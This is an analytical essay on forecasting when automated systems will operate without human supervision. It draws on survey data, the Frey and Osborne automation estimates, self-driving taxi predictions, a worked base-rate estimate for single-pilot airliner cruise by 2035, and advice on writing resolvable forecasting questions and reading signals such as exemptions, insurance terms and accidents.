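According to the Romanian business site Money.ro, EASA surveyed aviation professionals in 2024 and 2025 about specific uses of AI and found that they accepted it for analysis and assistance but wanted the ability to intervene in important decisions and clear rules on legal responsibility. Pilots' unions say similar things about smaller crews, though people in the industry are also protecting their own authority.

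EASA planned to ask the public in 2026 about five situations: drones that land themselves safely, AI that manages air traffic before flights depart, software that predicts faults in aircraft, aircraft that taxi by themselves, and AI that plans airport operations such as gates and delays. None of these involves boarding an airliner with one pilot, so a favourable result would be weak evidence that passengers accept the change airlines and pilots have argued about most. EASA also says the answers will not decide whether it certifies a system, and that public acceptance can't replace the technical tests.

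### Moral objection or unfamiliarity?

Someone who says "I would never let a machine do that" may be stating a principle or describing a first reaction. A forecaster needs to know which, because first reactions tend to pass.

One way to tell whether people doubt a machine's performance or object to a machine doing the job at all is to offer proof that it works. A nervous passenger should relax after learning that driverless lifts have fewer accidents, but better sermons would not persuade someone who thinks a machine can't be a priest. Friis and Riley did this with hypothetical machines. A stricter test would use real performance data, since people who will accept an imaginary perfect therapist may not believe a company that says it has built one.

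Another way to gauge an objection to automation is to ask what people want for others. Passengers who disliked automatic lifts could take the stairs, and didn't need their neighbours to do the same. People who object to something on moral grounds usually want nobody to do it, including those who would freely choose to. If most people who say they would refuse an AI judge would let other defendants have one, their objection is probably weaker than it sounds.

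Use is a better test of trust than stated opinion, but experience can raise or lower trust. Lift passengers saw the system work every time the doors opened at the right floor. Users may not notice AI's mistakes for weeks, or may hear about them from the news, so experience with it may not reassure them. In the 17 countries that the Melbourne researchers had also surveyed in 2022, people had become less trusting and more worried as AI spread. Built In's *Why Are Employees Pushing Back on Workplace AI?* reports Pew's 2025 figures, in which the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI had risen by 13 points in four years. These surveys can't show whether individuals changed their minds because they had used AI. Comparing residents' attitudes to robotaxis before and after the cars arrive in their city would be more informative.

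The slowest test of an objection is whether the next generation shares it. Many people condemned in vitro fertilisation before the first birth in 1978, but in a 2024 Gallup poll 82% of Americans considered it morally acceptable. Gallup has also asked about human cloning since 2001, and the share who accept it has stayed at around one in ten. This shows that an objection can last for two decades while the technology around it improves, but people have never had the chance to become familiar with human cloning, and the objection might not survive if they did.

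A single survey can't replace that kind of record. If 25-year-olds accept AI therapists more readily than 65-year-olds do, the younger group may keep that view for life or lose it when they have children. Young people may not be more accepting of AI, either. In a survey reported by Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026), 44% of Generation Z workers admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI strategy, compared with 29% of all workers.

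### What people say and what they do

That survey's result also depends on how it defines sabotage. Its examples include refusing to use the company's AI tools and deliberately producing poor work, but also putting company information into unapproved public AI tools. Employees who do that may like AI but find the company's version inadequate. Writer, one of the two organisations behind the survey, sells AI to businesses, and half of the 2,400 respondents were senior executives. The 29% is therefore not a reliable measure of how many workers want to keep AI out.

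People also behave differently when somebody is watching. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American remote workers to sort images with AI recommendations. They could win a longer contract if a human resources evaluator gave good feedback. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they followed its recommendations less often and did worse work.

These workers seem to have worried about how relying on the AI would look, though they did not distrust it more when they had an audience. A doctor or recruiter whose employer logs every agreement with the software may have the same worry, so a record designed to prevent automation bias could encourage them to override it needlessly. This worry may also affect surveys, since telling a pollster that human judgement matters sounds responsible and has no consequences for the respondent.

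The gap can be large even when people answer honestly. Early in 2025 the American Automobile Association found that only 13% of American drivers would trust a self-driving car to carry them, and about six in ten were afraid to ride in one. A year later Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week. These figures are compatible because a taxi company needs only willing riders, and people who distrust self-driving cars can choose another taxi.

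A company can therefore remove the driver long before most people approve, provided those who object can go elsewhere and don't persuade a legislature to step in. Objections matter more when the same arrangement applies to everyone. An airline that flew every plane with a single pilot would need nearly all of its passengers to accept it, and a defendant who objects to a court's use of automation can't choose a different court.

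## Forecasting where automation will settle

"Machines will replace pilots by 2035" can mean that a machine will be able to fly the aircraft, that regulators will allow it and airlines will use it, or that nobody will monitor the flight. These are separate forecasts with separate dates. Many people make bad predictions about automation by using evidence about one to support another.

### Three forecasts in one

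Lifts that could handle a busy office without an operator went on sale in about 1950, and owners began installing them at once. Yet the United States still had 37,000 lift operators in 1970. By contrast, the automated eye test for diabetics stopped needing a specialist as soon as the FDA authorised the software in 2018, but five years later few clinics used it.

Test results are good evidence of what a machine can do, but much weaker evidence of whether it will be permitted and adopted, which depends on who has to prove safety, who pays and who objects. When the last supervisor leaves depends on what that person costs and why they are there. A robotaxi company, for example, may keep its remote staff after most of the need for them is gone, because they cost so little per car.

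The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has published predictions with dates attached since 2018, makes a similar distinction in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026). He says that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and change across the economy move at very different speeds, and that people go wrong by jumping from one to another as if the speeds were the same.

The three events can also happen in an unexpected order. At one national digital agency, about 94% of development staff use generative AI every day while managers are still writing the rules for it. Michigan removed people from its fraud decisions even though the software was usually wrong, so the absence of a supervisor doesn't prove that the machine can do the job.

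### What the 47% measured

For *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) and a group of machine-learning researchers examined the job descriptions of 70 occupations. They labelled an occupation automatable if they thought existing computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data. The study did not predict that machines will take 47% of American jobs, though people often quote it as doing so.

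They then described 702 occupations using nine measures of abilities that were hard to automate, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. A statistical model fitted to the 70 labels and these measures gave each occupation a probability of being automatable. The 47% is the share of American workers in occupations with a probability of 70% or more.

When the researchers trained the model on half of their labels, it reproduced the other half well, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This shows that they had labelled the jobs consistently, but not that the labels were right, because the model would also have learned any mistake they shared about what would be hard to automate.

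Frey and Osborne thought these jobs could be automated over "perhaps a decade or two". They wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and left out wages, regulation and public resistance. They estimated what machines could do, but many readers took their number as a forecast of what employers would do.

Even as an estimate of what machines could do, the 47% figure depended heavily on method. In 2018 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, started from the same labels but allowed for people in the same occupation doing different tasks. It put only 10% of American jobs at high risk, according to the New Statesman. Frey told the magazine he still considered his own estimate the soundest available, but an estimate that changes this much after one reasonable adjustment is too unreliable to plan around.

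Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, checked the scores against American employment between 2019 and 2024 for the 70 occupations they could match. Employment fell by an average of 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in moderate-risk ones, and rose by an average of 8% in low-risk ones. Telemarketing, which the model had rated 99% likely to be automatable, lost half its jobs.

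The high-risk average counts every occupation equally, so a 131% rise in the number of fashion and other models pulled it up. Without them, the high-risk occupations shrank by about 6% on average, the same as the moderate group. The scores therefore seem to have separated safe jobs from unsafe ones to some extent, but they did not separate high-risk jobs from moderate-risk ones. The period also includes the pandemic, and Broady and colleagues do not claim that automation caused the changes.

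The model also got the order of automation wrong. It put most transport and logistics workers in the first wave, but driverless trucks are still rare. It classed journalists, software engineers and art directors as safe. In a reappraisal ten years later, Frey and Osborne acknowledged that language models and image generators had begun to do that kind of work.

Oxford Martin School's *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets say Oxford experts* expects most firms to keep a human in the loop because the models make things up. That reason weakens as the models make fewer mistakes. In Oxford Internet Institute's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*, Frey says that the difficulties identified in 2013 will keep limiting automation "in the absence of major breakthroughs". This forecast is hard to disprove, because anyone defending it can call any counterexample a major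 breakthrough.

### Too early and too late

Car companies have missed their own target dates for self-driving cars by years. In 2016 Ford announced that it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in a commercial ride service by 2021. It never launched the service, and it closed its self-driving venture in 2022. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year, but Tesla had 59 in June 2026.

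These companies were trying to attract investors and engineers, so the dates they predicted were partly advertising. But they also made the mistake of thinking that a good demonstration meant most of the work was done. A car that handles 99% of situations may be far from ready if the remaining 1% includes a dark traffic light, a fallen power line and a police officer waving it through.

Sceptics then made the opposite mistake. The Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described sceptics as "ultimately validated" because the authorities had ordered driverless taxis off San Francisco's streets. The order applied to Cruise, then owned by General Motors, after a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian. General Motors gave up on Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, but Waymo has since expanded to more cities.

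Forecasters have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected the best score to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts put the chance at 8.6%, and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on other questions, put it at 2.3%. A Google DeepMind system reached that standard in July 2025.

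Forecasting when a machine will be able to do a task is different from forecasting when it will work unsupervised, so errors in the two shouldn't be averaged. Experts expected progress on mathematics tests to take longer than it did, but a computer needs no permit to take a test and a wrong answer hurts nobody. Self-driving cars need permission, insurance and passengers, and companies predicted their arrival too early. Hinton's forecast about radiologists covered both questions, and it held up much better on reading images than on jobs. When a machine passes a benchmark years earlier than expected, forecasters should bring forward the date when it can do the task, but move the date when its supervisor leaves by much less.

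### Does everyone end up in the same place?

One view is that competition will eventually end human oversight of every automated system. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) gives the example of tax-preparation software that updates its own advice when the tax code changes. At first, the company's directors might need human specialists to check the updates. Once the software is better than the specialists, the directors need only make sure that it stays better, much as nobody checks a pocket calculator by hand. Fagan concludes that the erosion of oversight is "just a matter of time".

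Where customers object to automation, he expects companies to divide the service. Software might prepare the tax return while a person stays available in case of an audit. Resistance could plausibly shrink this way without anyone changing their mind, because companies would automate each part that customers accept.

Firms can face strong financial pressure to drop human checking. If checking costs a firm 2% of its revenue and its profit margin is 5%, a rival that drops it can earn 40% more profit or cut its prices. The best evidence that such pressure reduces human control comes from war, where the pressure is stronger. Ships' crews let guns fire at missiles without approving each shot, and jamming has pushed both sides in Ukraine to automate the last part of a drone's flight.

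But competition eliminates a human job only if rivals are free to eliminate it. Every European airline has to pay for two pilots, so none loses business to another over that expense. In Fagan's own field, American corporate law requires company directors to be human beings, however good software becomes. A board could still delegate nearly everything to software and be in charge in name only.

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work before they benefit from it. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and think that more and more human work will consist of directing and checking AI.

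The eye test supports them, since clinics were slow to adopt it even after regulators had approved it and insurers had agreed to cover it. Railways do too, since Paris took about seven years to convert a single metro line to automated operation.

AI agents are the best counterexample to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. A programmer can start using one in an afternoon without rewiring a building or asking a regulator, and many experienced users already let their agents act without approval. Institutions don't always cause delay either. Utah suspended its own rules so that software could renew prescriptions, and Britain dropped a general ban on automated decisions. The argument is also mainly about speed, so it would still hold if every supervisor eventually left, or if people kept jobs as checkers but no longer caught anything.

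According to a third view, countries and industries settle permanently at different levels of automation. Rio Tinto runs freight trains in Australia with nobody aboard, while American regulators require two people unless a railway qualifies for an exception. London's Victoria line still has operators, although Kobe has had a driverless line since 1981. Those who expect convergence can answer that such differences are temporary. In 1955, some office buildings had lift operators and others didn't, but almost none has them now.

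Whether a difference will last depends on its cause. Nervous tenants got used to automatic lifts within years. The Victoria line's tunnels will stay narrow as long as London uses them, and Germany will require a technical supervisor for driverless cars until its parliament repeals the law. Such physical and legal differences may disappear by 2080, but someone forecasting for 2035 can treat most of them as permanent. Over ten years, the third view fits regulated and physical systems best. Competition is the better guide to software that a firm can adopt without permission, and to weapons once fighting has started.

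### What people building these systems expect

For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners from fields including defence, cars, banking and telecoms in March and April 2026. The practitioners' organisations usually kept a human in the loop. Many expected to move to a human on the loop, with people watching and stepping in only when necessary, but few had done so. Nobody described an organisation where people only set the aims and limits and left the AI to work with little supervision.

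A consultant on underwater robots for the energy industry said a company might keep people in the loop at first, then remove them gradually as it gains confidence in the system. He also described a case in which engineers gave a $5 million vehicle more autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. After its third obstacle, the vehicle went off course until its emergency stop shut it down.

An architect of driver-assistance software was less confident that this process is working. He said the industry lacks methods to show that AI-based systems are safe, and that work on such methods is several steps behind what companies already deploy. If he is right, some organisations will put people on the loop because they are used to the machine, without having shown that it is ready.

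At a bank, by contrast, company policy requires a person in the loop for every AI system. The practitioner there accepted this limit on the bank's gains from AI in exchange for lower risk.

An architect of defence surveillance systems said that his country's law, rather than the technology, prevents a move to on-the-loop supervision, because it makes humans responsible for lethal decisions. He expected the law to change rapidly in an active conflict. A forecaster who sees a legal limit on a weapon should therefore consider how likely a war is, as well as how popular the law is.

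This was one person's opinion, but it has some support. Fear of an attack was enough to make Finland, Poland and the Baltic states leave the landmine treaty. Brooks has found that outside events usually delay a new technology, but in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* he acknowledges that very bad ones sometimes speed it up.

The sample can't show how common these expectations are, because Bosch and colleagues chose people for the variety of their experience, partly through their own contacts, and most of the interviews concerned AI that helps to write software. Engineers who expect to move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" are also predicting that their own work will succeed. Their view is good evidence of what companies will try, but weaker evidence of what regulators will allow.

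### One pilot in cruise by 2035

A forecaster might ask whether, by the end of 2035, an EU airliner will fly with one pilot in charge during cruise while the other rests. One starting point is the base rate, or how often similar things have happened before. Airliner crews fell from five people to two, with the last cut in 1981. There was no further cut in the 45 years from 1981 to 2025.

Laplace's rule turns such a record into a probability. After *n* years without an event, the chance that it happens in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). The rule assumes that, before looking at the record, every yearly chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After 45 years, the chance of no cut in the next year is 46/47, then 47/48 the year after, and so on. The product of the first ten fractions is 46/56, so the chance of at least one cut in ten years is 1 − 46/56, or about 18%.

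The starting date is arbitrary, and it makes a big difference:

| Start of the record | Cuts since then | Chance of another in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1946, when long flights might carry five | 3 | 38% |
| 1966, when two-pilot jets were new | 0 | 14% |
| 1981, when the American task force reported | 0 | 18% |

The first row uses the general form of Laplace's rule, in which the chance of a cut in the next year is (number of cuts + 1) / (*n* + 2). The second treats the two-pilot jets of the 1960s as the last real change, since large airliners only switched to two pilots later. Each date is defensible, and the calculation gives no basis for choosing between them.

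Using the base rate also assumes that every cut is equally hard. Letting one pilot sleep during cruise is a smaller change than removing the flight engineer. But it leaves nobody to notice if the other pilot falls ill, a problem that did not arise when the flight engineer was removed, because two pilots remained.

Another method is to list the steps that have to happen and multiply their probabilities. Suppose there is a 60% chance that manufacturers produce good enough safety evidence, a 60% chance that Europe changes the rule if they do, and a 70% chance that an airline then uses the new rule in time. The product is about 25%. These values are invented, so the calculation mainly shows what the answer depends on.

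The steps are linked, so their probabilities are easy to get wrong. A manufacturer is unlikely to spend years persuading a regulator unless an airline is waiting to buy, so the last probability might be 0.9 once a rule exists. That would raise the answer to 32%. Timing lowers it, because evidence that arrives in 2033 leaves two years to write a rule, train pilots and begin flights.

The chain also includes only one route. In 1984 the FAA let pilots fly some Citation jets alone before it had data on whether this was safe. If there is a 10% chance that Europe makes a similar exception when the evidence falls short, the total rises by about three percentage points. Leaving out a route makes a chain's answer too low, and so does adding steps without raising the probabilities of the others.

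If a foreign regulator approved such flights first, that could matter more than either, because airlines there could collect the safety data that European ones can't. Suppose there is a 30% chance of this happening, and the chance of good enough evidence is 0.85 if it does and 0.5 if it doesn't. The weighted average is about 0.6, the figure used above. The chain would give 36% with foreign approval and 21% without it.

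The 18% and 25% estimates are close, but they don't confirm each other, because a different starting date or different guesses would have moved them further apart. The 0.6 for safety evidence looks high, because EASA found the existing evidence insufficient in 2025 and plans to try new cockpit technology with two pilots first. Lowering that value to 0.4 reduces the 25% estimate to 17%. An estimate between 15% and 20% seems reasonable, and a forecaster who says 5% or 50% should be able to name the step they disagree with.

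### Writing a question that has an answer

Two forecasters could disagree about the answer to "Will airliners still have two pilots in 2035?" even after the date has passed. European rules already let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes, so one pilot is sometimes in charge alone today. A better question would be "By 31 December 2035, will an EU-certified airline have operated a scheduled passenger flight on which only one pilot was on duty for at least 60 minutes of cruise, under an approval that allows this routinely?"

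The 60 minutes exclude toilet breaks and naps. "Scheduled passenger flight" excludes test flights and cargo flights. Cargo deserves its own question because it may well come first. "Routinely" excludes a flight on which one pilot fell ill. The question should also specify who decides the answer, such as the aviation authority that issued the approval.

Driverless cars show how much can depend on such details. In 2018 Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would operate in fewer than 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He originally meant cars that needed no human help, but he now also counts services with remote staff if no safety driver sits in the front. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so he has already marked his prediction as correct.

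Brooks had also predicted that no driverless taxi service would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked, even in part of a city, before 2032. Many of Waymo's passengers would say that it does this now. Brooks points out that the service relies on customer-service agents, remote staff who advise the cars, and gig workers whom Waymo pays around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. He puts such cases in a category he calls "hemming and hawing". He is honest about the problem, but if he needs this category, he did not define clearly enough what would count.

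He contrasts Waymo with the warehouse robots his own company makes, which have no remote operators. Nobody approves or watches each movement, but people nearby can take hold of a robot and redirect it. Anyone who asks when "the last supervisor" will leave has to specify whether these people count.

Nominal oversight is harder to score because it looks like real oversight. Suppose a forecasting question in 2026 asks whether an official will still approve every refusal of a state benefit in 2035, and by then one official approves 2,000 refusals in an eight-hour day, at about 14 seconds each. The answer is yes, so the forecaster who expected people to stay in charge gets the credit, although the one who expected full automation was closer to the truth.

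Forecasters should ask what the person overseeing the system does. For example, they could ask whether officials catch at least a quarter of the errors that an auditor plants among their cases, or whether officials reversed any refusals in the past year for reasons the software had not supplied. The first question can be answered only if somebody carries out an audit, and organisations with nominal oversight have the least reason to commission one. Forecasters should therefore specify in advance how that question will be resolved if there is no audit.

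Even with good questions, forecasters wait a long time for feedback. If the flight happens, they still won't know whether 18% or 25% was the better estimate. Even 100 similar questions would barely distinguish the two, because the number of events could easily vary by five or more by chance. Forecasters learn faster from intermediate questions, such as whether EASA will publish a draft rule by 2030.

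### Signals that should move an estimate

A signal is useful if it is much more likely to appear when the event is coming than when it is not. Suppose a forecaster gives the one-pilot flight a 20% chance, or odds of one to four. They think a European regulator has a 60% chance of allowing a cargo trial by 2030 if the flight will eventually happen, and a 10% chance if it won't. The trial is then six times as likely if the flight is coming. If the regulator allows the trial by 2030, the odds of the flight rise to six to four, or 60%.

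If 2030 arrives without a trial, the estimate should fall to 10%. People often raise their estimates after each new announcement but forget to lower them when an expected step doesn't happen.

Exemptions are among the best signals because they show that someone with authority has accepted an argument for removing a person. Their strength as evidence depends on their terms. A trial that records hours and crew size can support a permanent rule, whereas the Citation exemptions lasted 42 years without producing a good comparison. A forecaster should also check when an exemption ends and who can revoke it. Utah's prescription agreement runs for only 12 months, so its renewal would be stronger evidence than its announcement.

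**Insurance terms** are useful for forecasting because an insurer loses its own money if it misjudges a risk. If it charges no more for an unattended warehouse than for one with a supervisor, it probably sees little value in that supervisor. If it excludes claims caused by AI, the owner has a reason to keep a person whose mistakes the policy covers. The coverage limit also matters, because an insurer that pays only the first $1 million of damage from a machine that could cause $500 million has accepted little of the risk.

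**Contract expiry** marks when an employer can ask for change, but the old terms often stay in force, so it doesn't show when workers will leave. An employer that offers guaranteed jobs in return for smaller crews, or prepares for a strike over them, is better evidence that crews will shrink. If the MTA settles its next contract without raising the issue of conductors, one-person crews on most lines within the following few years should become much less likely.

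**Accidents** are the easiest signal to overrate. An accident is more likely to stop a technology that people can easily do without. Frey and Osborne point out that a steam locomotive killed William Huskisson, a former cabinet minister, at the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in 1830, but the public took to the railways anyway. The *Hindenburg* fire of 1937 helped end passenger airships. Railways were much faster than the coaches they replaced, whereas airship passengers could take a liner and would soon be able to cross the Atlantic by aeroplane.

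A forecaster should also ask whether a human supervisor would have prevented the accident. Uber's fatal crash in 2018 happened with a safety driver in the seat, so it was a poor argument for simply keeping one. The case for a human is stronger if a driverless car fails to stop for a flagman whom any person would have noticed. Repeated accidents of one kind are stronger evidence than a single crash. Waymo pulled its cars back from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, according to Brooks.

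The legal effects of an accident may also arrive long after news coverage ends. The United States adopted its two-person crew rule for trains nearly 11 years after the Lac-Mégantic disaster. Someone who lowered their forecast for one-person trains in 2013, then raised it when regulators dropped the first proposal for the rule in 2019, would have been wrong by 2024.
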